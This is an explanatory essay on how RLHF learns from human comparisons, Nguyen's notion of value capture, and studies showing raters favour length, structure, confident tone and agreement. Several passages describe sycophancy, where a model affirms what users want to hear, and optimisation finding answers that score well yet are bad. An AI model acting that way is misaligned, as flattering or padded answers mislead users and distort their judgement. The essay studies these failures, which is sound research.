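# Learning values from people whose choices are distorted by metrics

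## How AI systems learn from people's choices

Companies that build chatbots and other AI assistants train them partly on human judgement. They show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and adjust the system to produce more answers like the ones people picked. This method treats choices as a guide to what people value, but choices can mislead in ordinary ways.

In an invented example, a rater, whose job is to compare answers, reads two responses to the question "Which is larger, 3/8 or 2/5?" One is a single line, "2/5, because 0.4 is more than 0.375." The other takes five sentences to praise the question, state that the answer is definitely 2/5, give the same two decimals, point out that 0.4 is larger, and repeat the result. Both answers are correct and have the same content. The rater picks the longer one, perhaps because she took length for care, or assurance for knowledge. Length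 and assurance are cues, which are easily noticed features of an answer that can stand in for its quality.

The case raises two questions. The first is whether a system trained on many thousands of picks like hers would inherit her lean, in the sense of producing long, assured answers where a short one would have served her better. The second is whether it would help to ask her for a considered judgement instead of a quick one.

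### From comparisons to a trained system

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the recipe that OpenAI established in 2022 with InstructGPT and reused, with small changes, for ChatGPT. Developers start with a base model, which can only continue a piece of text. They first train it on roughly 10,000 examples of questions with good answers, so that it answers a question instead of adding to it. They then bring in people's preferences in three steps.

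**Comparisons.** The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a rater says which is better. Developers ask for comparisons because people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. But a comparison records only that one answer beat the other, and both may be wrong. In Anthropic's early work on its Claude models, raters could mark the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but Anthropic reduced each rating to a win or loss before training, so slight and strong preferences counted the same.

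**The reward model.** Next, developers turn the wins and losses into scores. They use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that gives every item a score $r$ and ties the chance that A beats B to the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. Adding the same amount to every score changes nothing, so scores are meaningful only relative to other scores for the same prompt. The reward model that assigns these scores is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and an answer. Training adjusts the model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of $-\ln P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$. The InstructGPT team used about 33,000 prompts for this step.

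Now suppose that raters who compare answers with the same content pick the longer one 60% of the time. Write $\Delta$ for the score of the longer answer minus the score of the shorter, and $\sigma(\Delta)$ for the resulting chance that the longer one wins. The average loss is

$$-0.6 \ln \sigma(\Delta) - 0.4 \ln\bigl(1 - \sigma(\Delta)\bigr)$$

and it is smallest where $\sigma(\Delta) = 0.6$. Solving for the gap gives $\Delta = \ln(0.6/0.4) = \ln 1.5$, about 0.405. A reward model that fits these pairs exactly will therefore give the longer answer 0.405 extra points for no extra content. The figure comes out the same whether every rater leans slightly toward length or six raters in ten always pick the longer answer and the other four never do.

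More data would not shrink that gap, only make the estimate of 0.405 more precise. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that methods of this family treat people as "noisily rational", meaning that they tend to choose what is better by their own standards but make random mistakes. Random mistakes, such as occasionally clicking the wrong button, average out over enough comparisons. The errors of a rater who is swayed by length do not, because they all go in the same direction.

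**Optimization.** In the last step the system answers a fresh batch of prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers do not let it chase the score without limit. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

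where $\pi$ is the system in training, $x$ a prompt, $y$ its answer and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model as it stood before this step. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the system's probabilities have moved from where they started; it is zero if nothing has changed. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving. A large $\beta$ keeps the system close to its starting point, and a small one leaves it freer to pursue reward. The penalty exists because the reward model is only a proxy for quality, and a system that pursues a proxy hard enough will find answers that score well and are bad. How strongly training or selection pushes toward high-scoring answers is the optimization pressure, which in this formula rises as $\beta$ falls.

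### Other sources of the signal

RLHF is now one of several training stages. For mathematics and code, developers can often replace the rater with an automatic check of whether the answer is right or the program runs. They still use preferences where no such check exists, such as when judging which explanation is clearer or which tone is kinder. Those preferences need not come from paid raters or pass through a reward model.

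Direct preference optimization, introduced in 2023, doesn't use a separate reward model. It trains the system directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the starting model. This simplifies training but doesn't change the data, so if people chose the longer answer in 60% of pairs, the system can still learn to favor length.

AI models can replace people as raters. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, the earliest large-scale example, a language model picks the better of two answers using a written principle. Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs about a dollar or more in 2026, and one AI comparison less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data are noisy but low in bias, while AI judgements are consistent but biased. He also warns that human preference data carry biases toward verbose answers, certain formats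 and agreement with the user, so "low" has to mean low relative to AI judgements.

Engagement data (clicks, purchases, time spent) are collected without asking people for their judgement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that many recommender systems are built on the assumption that the item a person is most likely to engage with is the one that person finds most rewarding. Stanford's course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* illustrates the problem with two reviewers at a scientific conference. One writes 800-word reviews and the other writes 400-word reviews, which makes the first seem more thorough. But the first is a professor with a light teaching load, and the second is a postdoctoral researcher who works sixty hours a week and writes reviews at midnight. Behaviour reflects circumstances as well as preferences, and behaviour logs usually omit the circumstances.

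### Four kinds of preference

Economists debated the gap between choice and preference long before anyone trained a chatbot. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert cites Amartya Sen's 1973 argument that choosing something is not the same as preferring it, and Albert Hirschman's 1984 argument that people also have preferences about their own preferences. The word "preference" covers at least four things, and the rater with her two fractions can illustrate each.

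A person's *revealed preference* is the preference an observer infers from what she chooses, clicks or rates higher. If she picks the longer of two answers, then by this measure she prefers it. Ordinary RLHF data contain only this kind of information about her.

Her *stated preference* is what she says she prefers. Ask her before her shift what makes a good answer to an arithmetic question, and she might reply that it should be correct and brief. She would be quite sincere, and an hour later she would still pick the long one. (Usage varies: Zhi-Xuan and colleagues class direct comparisons between options as stated preferences. Here a pick between two answers counts as revealed, because the developer infers from it what she wants.)

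Her *reflective preference* is what she endorses after thinking it over, or once she knows the consequences. A colleague might show her both answers again, point out that they contain the same information and give her time to think. Or she might have since helped a child through forty such questions and grown tired of the preamble. If she now favours the short answer, that is her reflective preference. But if she still favours the long one, because she has seen that the child follows better when somebody spells out each step, then her first choice was not a mistake.

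A person's *idealized preference* is what she would want under conditions that no one is actually in, such as full information and faultless reasoning. Nobody can collect it from her, so someone has to work it out by argument or with a model, and others may dispute the result. The philosopher Iason Gabriel set out a well-known list of possible goals for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with what people want or value. *Position* (2024), a paper on alignment between humans and AI, summarizes his list, which includes doing what a person's behaviour reveals that they prefer and doing what they would want if they were rational and informed. One problem with following behaviour, according to the summary, is that people have preferences for things that harm them. The reflective preference of an actual, imperfect person lies between the preference her behaviour reveals and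 her idealized preference.

### The inheritance argument

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term "value capture" for cases where a simplified, externally supplied version of a value comes to dominate a person's practical reasoning. This would be true of the rater if she had used a scoring sheet for so long that she now judged how good an explanation is by the points it would earn.

The argument that AI systems inherit distortions from people can start from something weaker. It needs only metric-distorted preferences, which follow a cue or a metric where this departs from what the person's richer values would favour. It has four premises:

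1. People often judge answers by cues, such as length, confidence and agreement with what they already believe.
2. Training on those judgements picks up the cues, so that the reward model gives higher scores to answers that display them.
3. Optimization strengthens the cues, so that they shape the system's answers more than they shaped the raters' picks.
4. The cue-driven judgements are not what people value.

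If all four hold, a system trained this way will favour the cues at the expense of what people value, perhaps more heavily than the raters did.

The argument needs each premise. If people did not rely on cues, there would be nothing to pass on. If the reward model did not pick up the cues, the raters' lean would stay in the data and do no harm. If optimization did not strengthen it, a 60% lean among raters might remain a mild habit of the system. These premises can be studied through experiment and mathematics, and the path from rater to system is fairly well mapped for at least one failure. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces it for sycophancy, the tendency of a system to affirm what the user believes or wants to hear at the cost of accuracy or sound judgement. In the paper's analysis, optimization can amplify a bias in the reward but does not create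 one, so the search for the bias's origin has to return to the human comparisons.

Counting people's picks cannot settle a claim about what they value. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) argues that preference judgements can be evidence about values but are not interchangeable with them, because a choice in one context does not capture everything a person values. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) explains that the two can differ because values are supposed to be what people really care about, while preferences depend on their current understanding of the options. The rater thought the long answer was the more careful one. If she learned that it wasn't, her preference might change, although she would still care about getting an answer that is right and easy to use.

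Much technical work does not examine this step. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) reviewed 94 alignment papers and found that 90% treated values as measurable, most often through human preferences, though the papers largely left "values" undefined.

A serious objection to the fourth premise is that the cue may be part of what people value. Lambert argues that the style of information is crucial to how people learn it, and he gives the example of a user who panics the night before a presentation. The user could get blunt advice to practise, sleep and stop overthinking, or much the same advice after an acknowledgement of the stress. A rater who picks the warmer reply is responding to tone, and few people would call her mistaken. Length can matter in the same way, since a beginner may need steps that an expert would skip. The fourth premise therefore needs separate support for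 each cue and each question. An experiment that finds raters leaning toward long answers supports the first premise but has no bearing on the fourth.

Developers can try to keep the same training method but change the data by asking raters for considered judgements. If the rater prefers the short answer on reflection, developers could train on that preference, and the system would learn from a judgement she stands behind. This works only if reflection weakens the cue's influence on her. A rater who has absorbed the standards of her scoring sheet could spend an hour on the two fractions and still defend the long answer because it would earn more points.

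## What value capture is, and how it differs from error, shortcut and taste

More time to think would help a rater who picked the long answer in a hurry, but it might not help one who has adopted her scoring sheet's criteria as her own values. Nguyen's account of value capture gives a way to distinguish these two raters, though his examples come mostly from exercise, universities and social media.

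### Nguyen's definition

*Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) opens with a long trip to Europe that a relative of Nguyen's had planned with two friends, John and Shelley. The relative was looking forward to museums, operas and slow dinners. John and Shelley wore Fitbits, which count steps. They refused to go to the opera because it involved too little walking, and they cancelled dinners when they had not reached the day's target. Nguyen guesses that they never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. The step count was clear, and they had no comparable number for the other things they cared about.

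He says that value capture happens when three conditions hold:

1. An agent has rich, subtle or half-formed values, or is still developing them.
2. The agent lives or works in a larger setting, often an institution, that presents an explicit expression of some value, typically in a simplified, standardized or quantified form.
3. That expression, taken over without modification, comes to dominate the agent's reasoning about what to do in the relevant area of life.

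The agent can be a person or a group, such as a university department that agrees it cares most about students' curiosity and then bases its daily decisions on their evaluation scores. In *The Score* (2026), his book for general readers, Nguyen explains that he took the name "value capture" from "regulatory capture", in which officials come to serve the companies they are supposed to oversee.

The words "without modification" exclude the many values that people take from others and then adapt. Most people's values come from outside. A friend taught Nguyen to hear what was thrilling in live jazz, for example, and over the years he worked out for himself what moved him in it. Because he adapted the value, this was not value capture. The definition applies whether or not the person consents. Someone who buys a Fitbit hoping that the step count will take over their motivation has undergone value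 capture if it does.

### Proxies under control

Nguyen sets a high bar for the third condition, that the metric dominate. In his example, he wants to be healthy, which to him means feeling good in his body, doing complicated physical tasks comfortably and no longer feeling clumsy and broken from too much time on his laptop. He cannot keep all of that in mind during a busy day, so he wears a Fitbit and aims for steps. A few months later he asks whether he is happier and whether his body works better. If so, he carries on. If not, he drops the step count and tries something else, or keeps it and adds other goals. He may think about nothing but steps on an ordinary afternoon, but he is not captured, because he still judges the step count by what it does for his health.

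Responding to an incentive is not value capture either. In the Tanner Humanities Center podcast *Scoring systems, games, and value capture*, Nguyen describes someone who works for money to support a family and make art. That person may have a hard life, but can still step back and ask how much of it the money is worth. Someone who has come to care only about money can no longer step back and ask that.

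Capture comes in two forms. In *wholesale capture*, the metric replaces the value, and the person describes her value differently as a result. For example, someone who went into her career for joy now cares about the money, and would say so. In *application capture*, the person describes her value as before but applies it differently. Nguyen's example is an academic who says throughout his career that he values truth, wisdom and understanding. But he judges an article by its citations and the journal's rank, and his career by his total citations and his university's status. He then writes more papers like the ones that did well. Nguyen suspects that this form is just as common as the wholesale one. It is also harder to detect, since the academic would still give the same answers to a questionnaire about his values.

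Application capture and a controlled proxy look alike from outside, because in both cases the person describes their value richly and acts by a number. The difference is whether the person ever reviews the number in light of the value and would change it if it served the value badly. Nobody can observe this in a single decision. People also drift from one into the other. Nguyen reports that many people have told him they put on a Fitbit for health or happiness and found, years later, that they had forgotten the larger goal.

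Noticing value capture may not be enough to reverse it. In *The Score*, Nguyen recalls starting a diet to ease his joints and becoming preoccupied with the number on the scale. He realized that his weight no longer reflected his health, and at that point he should have been able to drop the number or adjust it, but he kept chasing it. A single recollection cannot show how common this is, but it is a reason not to assume that people who notice the problem will correct it.

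### Why people take on metrics

People who work in institutions have to use metrics, but they could use them in reports and funding requests without caring about them. Nguyen gives several reasons why they so often come to care.

One is cognitive fluency, psychologists' term for how easy a piece of information feels to process. People tend to accept a claim more readily when it feels easy to process. This is sometimes sensible, because people usually process information better in fields they know well. But people also accept a claim more readily when they have seen it before or when the font is more legible, and neither affects whether the claim is true. Nguyen reasons that because numbers are so familiar, an evaluation in numbers will seem more credible than it should. Psychologists found the effects of repetition and fonts in experiments. Applying them to metrics is Nguyen's own suggestion,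 though he also cites historians and sociologists who document excessive trust in numbers.

Metrics also make it easy to justify what one does. An academic can simply say that her paper has four hundred citations, while a colleague who says that his paper finally made sense of a puzzle that had bothered him since college has to explain much more. 99% Invisible's *The Score*, an episode on Nguyen's book, describes the looks he gets at dinner parties when he tells other adults that he spends his free time learning yo-yo tricks. If he were trying to beat a record, they would understand at once. Nguyen thinks this ease misleads people, because being able to explain something is usually a sign of understanding it. But a metric is easy to explain because its designers removed whatever a stranger would not follow.

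Adopting a metric as a goal can also be a relief. Nguyen's earlier work was on games, which give players a goal so explicit that they know exactly what to do and, afterwards, how well they did. Ordinary values are seldom that explicit. A parent with a free hour has to weigh the children against a hobby and unanswered email, with no rule for deciding. Someone who adopts a metric gets some of the clarity of a game in the rest of life. If everyone nearby adopts the same metric, they also don't have to explain to each other what they care about.

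### What capture costs

Nguyen objects to value capture because he thinks values should fit the person who holds them. In an account he takes from the philosopher Elijah Millgram, people find their working values, such as what to aim for in a sport or a job, by experience rather than by deducing them from a general idea of the good life. They try a goal, notice whether living by it leaves them absorbed or bored and miserable, and adjust it. Values adjusted this way suit the person who holds them, so they are more likely to give that person a good life. A captured person skips the adjustment and lives by a standard that other people designed for other purposes.

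Nguyen's own example is rock climbing, where climbers agree on a difficulty grade for each route. Most beginners try to work their way up the grades, and some flourish. But Nguyen's climbing days filled with dread and a sense of inadequacy. He started looking instead for elegant routes, which he climbed as delicately as he could, and he came home from climbing trips restored. If he had treated the grades as the whole point of climbing, he would have had no reason to change.

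Nguyen argues that a better metric would not remedy value capture, because the features that make a metric good for an institution make it a poor value for a person. He uses an example from the historian Theodore Porter. People in England once measured land in hides, and a hide was enough land to support an average family. A hide was therefore smaller in a fertile valley than on poor ground, and only someone who knew the district could say how big it was. An acre is the same size everywhere, so a distant official can keep records in acres, but acreage doesn't show whether a family could live on the land. Large institutions need measures that anyone can apply in the same way anywhere, so they prefer measures that omit what only local people know. An individual then cannot adjust the measure to suit herself, as when she cannot change how a Fitbit counts steps.

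An earlier version of the paper based its argument on autonomy, meaning a person's control over her own life. Nguyen dropped that argument because it could not withstand work by feminist philosophers, among others, on how even autonomous people get many of their values from those around them. He remains undecided whether a better version is possible. The current argument, from fit, does not depend on autonomy, so it has the advantage of applying even to people who choose capture freely and with full information. A value can fit them badly even if they agreed to it.

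The argument is also limited, because it treats control over one's values as a means to a better life. If a particular person's own adjustments would go worse than the metric, or if the metric happens to suit her, the argument gives her little reason to resist. Nguyen accepts this. He says he does not claim that capture is always wrong, and he compares it to other kinds of outsourcing, where people give up a close fit for speed and convenience. For cutting carbon emissions or raising vaccination rates, he thinks a precise, shared target can be well worth the loss. In Prospect's *C Thi Nguyen* (2026), he says engineers often grasp his position before philosophers do, because they deal with trade-offs constantly.

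### Five reasons for picking the longer answer

These distinctions apply to the rater who picked the longer of two answers about 3/8 and 2/5. Suppose a colleague tells her that the longer answer only gives the same reasoning in more words. Her response will depend on why she picked it.

She may have been rushing to get through two hundred pairs and chosen the bigger block of text at a glance. In that case she switches to the short answer without argument, because she never had a view about length to give up. If she is still rushing, she may do the same on the next pair.

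Or she may have read both answers and wrongly inferred that the long one was more reliable, because in her experience people who write more have usually taken more care. Extra time alone would not have corrected her, but she changes her pick once she learns that the additional sentences added nothing. After enough padded answers, she will stop trusting length. If she had knowingly adopted "longer is more careful" as a shortcut and checked now and then whether it still worked, length would have been a proxy under her control, as step count is for Nguyen.

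A rater with a real taste for detail keeps her pick because she finds the comparison easier to follow when it is spelled out, with 0.4 and 0.375 side by side. She values the extra sentences for how they help a reader, so she would happily cut the praise for the question, and she would turn against a long answer that left her more confused. She has made no error, even if she picked up the taste from a teacher who always insisted that she show her working.

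Suppose instead that she has spent a year with a scoring sheet that gives one point for restating the question, one for showing the working and one for confirming the result. If her colleague asks what makes a good answer, she still says that it should be correct and easy to use. She agrees that the two answers have the same content, but she marks the long one higher because it is "more complete", by which she means that it has more of what the sheet counts. This is application capture. If her colleague asks whether a child would find the long answer easier to use, she may feel a conflict, since by her own description the short answer could be the better one. She might change her mark, or she might see the conflict and still go back to the sheet for the next pair, as Nguyen went back to the scale.

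In wholesale capture, she would feel no conflict. She would say that a good answer is one that gets three points. She would accept her colleague's remark as true and see no reason to change anything.

All five picks enter the data as the same win for the longer answer. The colleague's remark distinguishes only some of them. A rater who chose in haste or from a mistaken inference changes her pick after hearing it. A rater who keeps her pick may have a taste for detail or may be captured, and under wholesale capture she will defend her choice as sincerely as someone who likes detail.

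Changing the sheet would better distinguish taste from capture. If it stopped rewarding restatements of the question, a rater with a taste for detail would still like the same answers, while a captured rater's idea of a good answer would change with the sheet. Her marks at work could still mislead, because a rater who wants to keep her job will follow the new sheet whatever she thinks of it. She would then be responding to an incentive, which Nguyen, in the Tanner Humanities Center podcast, distinguishes from capture. It would help to know which answer she would read to a child at home, where nobody awards points. If she chose by the sheet even there, that would be strong evidence of capture. If she did not, she might still be captured at work if she never asked there whether the sheet picks out good answers.

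### Which cases fit the term

In the two cases of capture just described, the scoring sheet captured the rater, and the sheet happened to reward long answers. Length by itself does not meet Nguyen's definition, which requires an explicit expression of value that a person's surroundings present to her. Nobody has presented this rater with a word count as a statement of how good an answer is; she noticed the length herself. The same is true of an assured tone. When she favours an answer because it agrees with what she already believes, the standard does not come from her surroundings at all.

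The requirement is somewhat looser than "a number imposed from above". *The Score* allows that a slogan or a simplified set of beliefs can capture people as a metric does. And, as Prospect points out about the climbing grades, nobody imposed a game on Nguyen's climbs; he adopted an existing scale himself. So a rater's preference for longer answers could count as capture if her trainers kept repeating that a thorough answer is a better answer and she accepted the maxim without examining it, but not if there was no maxim, score or rule of that kind.

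Several things around AI training come closer to value capture, and it matters whose values each could capture. A count of likes beside a post is explicit, public and numerical. It is most likely to capture the values of the person posting, such as someone who joined to talk to people and now writes whatever gets likes. A reader who clicks "like" may just be amused. A reader who takes a high count as a hint that a post is worth her time is using it as information, which Nguyen also excludes from capture.

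When a leaderboard ranks AI models by users' votes, the developer is the one whose values might be captured. The users who vote may not care about the ranking at all. Nguyen's definition includes groups, so it would cover a team that set out to build a helpful assistant and now takes "helpful" to mean rising in the rankings. A team that wants a higher rank only to attract customers, and would ignore the ranking if customers did, is responding to an incentive instead.

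Annotation guidelines, the written instructions on what raters should reward, can capture the values of the raters themselves. They state explicitly what counts as a good answer, in a form meant to bring different people to the same verdict, so they satisfy Nguyen's second condition almost by design. But a rater who applies them at work and thinks some of them silly is not captured. A new rater who has no settled idea of a good explanation and takes one straight from the guidelines may well be, because Nguyen's definition covers people who adopt a ready-made value before they have worked out their own.

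A quality score for the raters themselves would be closest to the case of the academic and his citations. Suppose an employer shows each rater the percentage of her picks that match the majority. She began by trying to judge well and would still say that this is her aim, but she now uses the percentage to decide how well she is judging, which is application capture. If most of her colleagues lean toward long answers, she will learn to pick long answers too, even if she has no lean of her own, because those picks raise her score. Length is not itself a metric, but in this case it affects her choices through one.

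A rater who is swayed by length or confidence, with no such standard behind it, only resembles a captured person. The resemblance is more than superficial, since in both cases something easy to read replaces something hard to judge, and Nguyen's explanation from fluency would apply to a crisp, assured paragraph as well as to a number. But an ordinary choice driven by such cues is at most a metric-distorted preference, which is all the inheritance argument needs. If the choice comes from a real taste for detail, it is not metric-distorted.

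## Evidence that people judge answers by length, confidence and agreement

The first premise of the inheritance argument is that people often judge answers by cues such as length, confidence and agreement. Researchers test this in two ways. One is to search existing preference data for features more common in chosen answers than in rejected ones. These data record real choices, but a longer or more confident answer may also be better in ways nobody measured. The other is to write two versions of an answer that differ in a single feature and ask people to choose. This comes closer to isolating the cue's effect, though the pairs can be artificial. The two methods give opposite results for some cues.

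Cues such as length and confidence are likely to matter most where faults are hard to see. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers mark the errors in 900 texts, mostly AI-written summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. A separate group rated the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. Refusals to answer lowered the ratings most. Factual errors and errors in reproducing what the request said lowered them much less. The workers also agreed more about refusals (0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) than about facts (0.64). Few of them were clicking at random, since they gave a lower rating more than 97% of the time when the researchers slipped in an answer to a different question.

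### Length and format

In the same data, ratings rose with length until the answers became repetitive. People may like length itself, or the longer answers may have been more informative.

To separate the two, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, took 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. A language model rewrote an answer to each question to make it longer, then rewrote that longer version to make it shorter, with instructions to change nothing else. Both versions were rewrites, so any traces of rewriting would appear in both. Three paid workers in the United States or Britain judged each pair, and the majority decided.

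They chose the longer version in only 30 of the 89 pairs that had a majority winner (33.7%). With so few pairs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 44%, but that whole range is below half. Unlike the rater with her two fractions, these workers tended to reject padding.

The padding was rather heavy, however. In the paper's example, a ten-word sentence on the benefits of exercise becomes a long one about "muscular fortification" and cortisol. People who reject padding like that might still welcome an extra paragraph of clear explanation, even if it told them nothing new.

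Format gave the opposite result, as the preference for structure was stronger once the researchers had isolated it. The reward models in the study chose the version with more structure, such as a numbered list, 89.5% of the time, and the workers chose it about as often. In 2,500 pairs from a collection that developers use to train reward models, the list won 65.5% of the time when only one of the two answers was a list.

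Jargon showed the opposite pattern. An answer with jargon beat one without it 54.4% of the time in the training pairs, but only 20.9% of the time in the isolated pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that a feature is more noticeable when little else differs. Technical terms in ordinary answers may also tend to come with expertise, and people may have been choosing the expertise. The training collection combines several datasets with different origins, so the isolated pairs are the better guide to what people do.

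Chatbot Arena has a statistical method for separating style from the rest of an answer. The site ranks models by fitting the Bradley-Terry model to users' votes. In a 2024 post, *Does style matter?*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added a term for style:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\bigl(r_A - r_B + \gamma \cdot z\bigr)$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two models, and $z$ contains the differences between their answers in length and in the use of headings, bold type and lists. The weights $\gamma$ estimate how much each difference sways voters, and length had by far the largest weight. If a model wins mainly by writing long answers, the style term accounts for part of its advantage and its score falls. With this adjustment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose in the ranking, while GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell.

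The votes therefore follow style enough to reorder models, but the adjustment cannot explain why. If a model writes longer answers because it covers more of the question, the style term takes away credit that the model earned. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that features like length are partly informative about quality and correlated with one another. The size of the effect also varies by dataset. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of human comparisons, and found that length and other simple features had only weak effects individually, though combinations of them mattered.

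Length can also affect how much people believe an answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States to read a model's explanation of its answer and estimate the probability that the answer was correct. In one experiment, with 179 of these people, they tested three lengths of explanation and three levels of how certain it sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer even when the extra length did not make it more accurate.

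People also overestimated the accuracy of the models' ordinary explanations. That finding depends partly on the choice of questions, because the researchers deliberately included many that the models were unsure about, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. The effect of length avoids this problem because it comes from comparing longer explanations with shorter ones.

People may rely on length mainly when they can't judge the content. Most participants in the experiment where people trusted longer explanations lacked the expertise to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, so they had little besides the explanation to judge by. The workers who rejected padding needed no expertise to see that a sentence about exercise was bloated. These two studies can't establish that this difference explains the results, because one measured belief and the other measured choice.

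### Confidence

Hosking and colleagues also tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They gave AI models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or in a cautious, uncertain way, and crowdworkers marked the errors without seeing the instructions. The researchers then checked a subset of about 300 answers themselves. After they excluded refusals, the shares of answers with factual errors were:

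| Instruction to the model | Errors according to crowdworkers | Errors according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three groups by number of errors in the reverse of the correct order. They reported the most errors in the cautious answers, which had the fewest, apparently because they were shorter and made fewer claims. In the authoritative answers, the crowdworkers reported about one error for every eleven that the researchers found.

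The right-hand column is less certain than the middle one. The researchers' subset covered five kinds of instruction, two of them about simple or complex language. If the answers were split evenly, each kind would have about sixty, and the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% would be two or three answers. The finding that crowdworkers were wrongly suspicious of cautious answers is more certain.

Confident answers also got better ratings. The correlation between how assertive an answer seemed and its overall quality score was 0.68, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which caused which, since people may also find an answer more confident because they already think it is good. To make the model sound cautious, the researchers told it to respond as if it were unfamiliar with the topic, which could easily make the content worse as well as the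 tone.

A confident tone raised ratings only slightly above those for an ordinary tone, while a cautious tone got the lowest ratings. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found a similar asymmetry in preference data, with a bias against uncertainty but no sign of a preference for certainty. They searched four datasets for expressions of certainty, such as "I'm certain it's", and of uncertainty, such as "I think it's" or "maybe". Expressions of certainty were slightly more common in rejected texts than in chosen ones (2.95% against 2.72%), the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Expressions of uncertainty were also more common in rejected texts (5.02% against 4.47%). In direct comparisons, people chose texts expressing uncertainty 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than those expressing certainty.

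An experiment in the same paper helps explain this. Twenty-five people saw difficult questions about capital cities, each with only the opening words of an AI system's reply, and decided whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up. They relied on emphatic openings nearly 90% of the time, and on plain ones such as "The answer is" just as often, because a plain statement already sounded confident to them. With hedged openings, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

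Avoiding hedged answers can be sensible. When Zhou and colleagues tested nine language models on multiple-choice questions, answers that expressed uncertainty were right 32% of the time, and those that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time. A rater who marks down hedged answers will therefore often mark down wrong ones, and the preference data do not show whether she disliked the hedge or the mistake. However, a reader who trusts every confident answer will still be wrong almost half the time.

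People can learn to use a system's confidence well when it is reliable. In a longer game, new groups of 25 played fifty rounds, gaining a point for relying on a correct answer and losing one for relying on a wrong answer. When the system sounded sure only if it was right, players made the correct decision 97% of the time. For another group, the system gave five confident wrong answers in the first twenty rounds. Its confidence was fully reliable in the last thirty, but these players made the correct decision only 86% of the time in those rounds. Players who had instead seen five hedged but correct answers did so 98% of the time. Confident wrong answers therefore harmed later decisions more than hedged correct ones did, at least over fifty rounds and on questions that the players had no other way to answer.

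### Agreement

The claim that people reward agreement comes largely from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They described pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF by 23 features, including whether an answer matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences. They then estimated how much each feature changed the chance that a person would choose an answer, with the other features held equal. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, though they describe the resulting push toward agreement as moderate.

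Later studies found a less consistent effect. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets. Personal advice is a useful test because it often has no factually correct answer, and flattery takes the form of reassurance. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and indirect language than the rejected ones, but they were no more likely to suggest indirect action or accept the user's framing of the problem.

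Whether agreement is a fault depends on whether the user is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) therefore took the validity of the user's claim into account when grading answers in the datasets Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but many pairs were tied, the size of the difference varied between datasets, and the widest gaps often appeared where agreement was appropriate. Part of the apparent preference for flattery was therefore a preference for answers that agreed with users whose claims were valid. The remaining pressure toward agreement varies with the topic, how open the user is to other views, and how the researchers collected the choices.

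Bharadwaj and colleagues found that flattery made no difference when they isolated it. They wrote 100 questions that expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, and produced a more and a less agreeable answer to each. Workers chose the more agreeable answer about half the time. But the opinions were not the workers' own, and a worker who didn't share an opinion had no reason to feel flattered by an answer that agreed with it. On Chatbot Arena, by contrast, people vote on answers to their own questions.

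Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied people with a personal stake in the answer. *From Preference Data to Personalization* reports their finding that users can prefer and trust sycophantic advice about their relationships with other people, which gives developers an incentive to keep providing it. In the experiments, people who received such advice about a conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. This is relevant to both the first and fourth premises, because a person who wants to end a quarrel may give a high rating to an answer that makes it harder to end.

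### Pay, haste and fatigue

Raters under time pressure have more reason to rely on whatever they can see quickly. Hosking and colleagues paid £0.60 for checking a pair of answers for errors, and the median worker earned a little over £13 an hour. At that rate, a worker spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error, with instructions to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. Anyone would miss some errors at that speed. Haste alone does not explain why workers reported fewer errors in the authoritative answers, but it could explain why they relied on tone.

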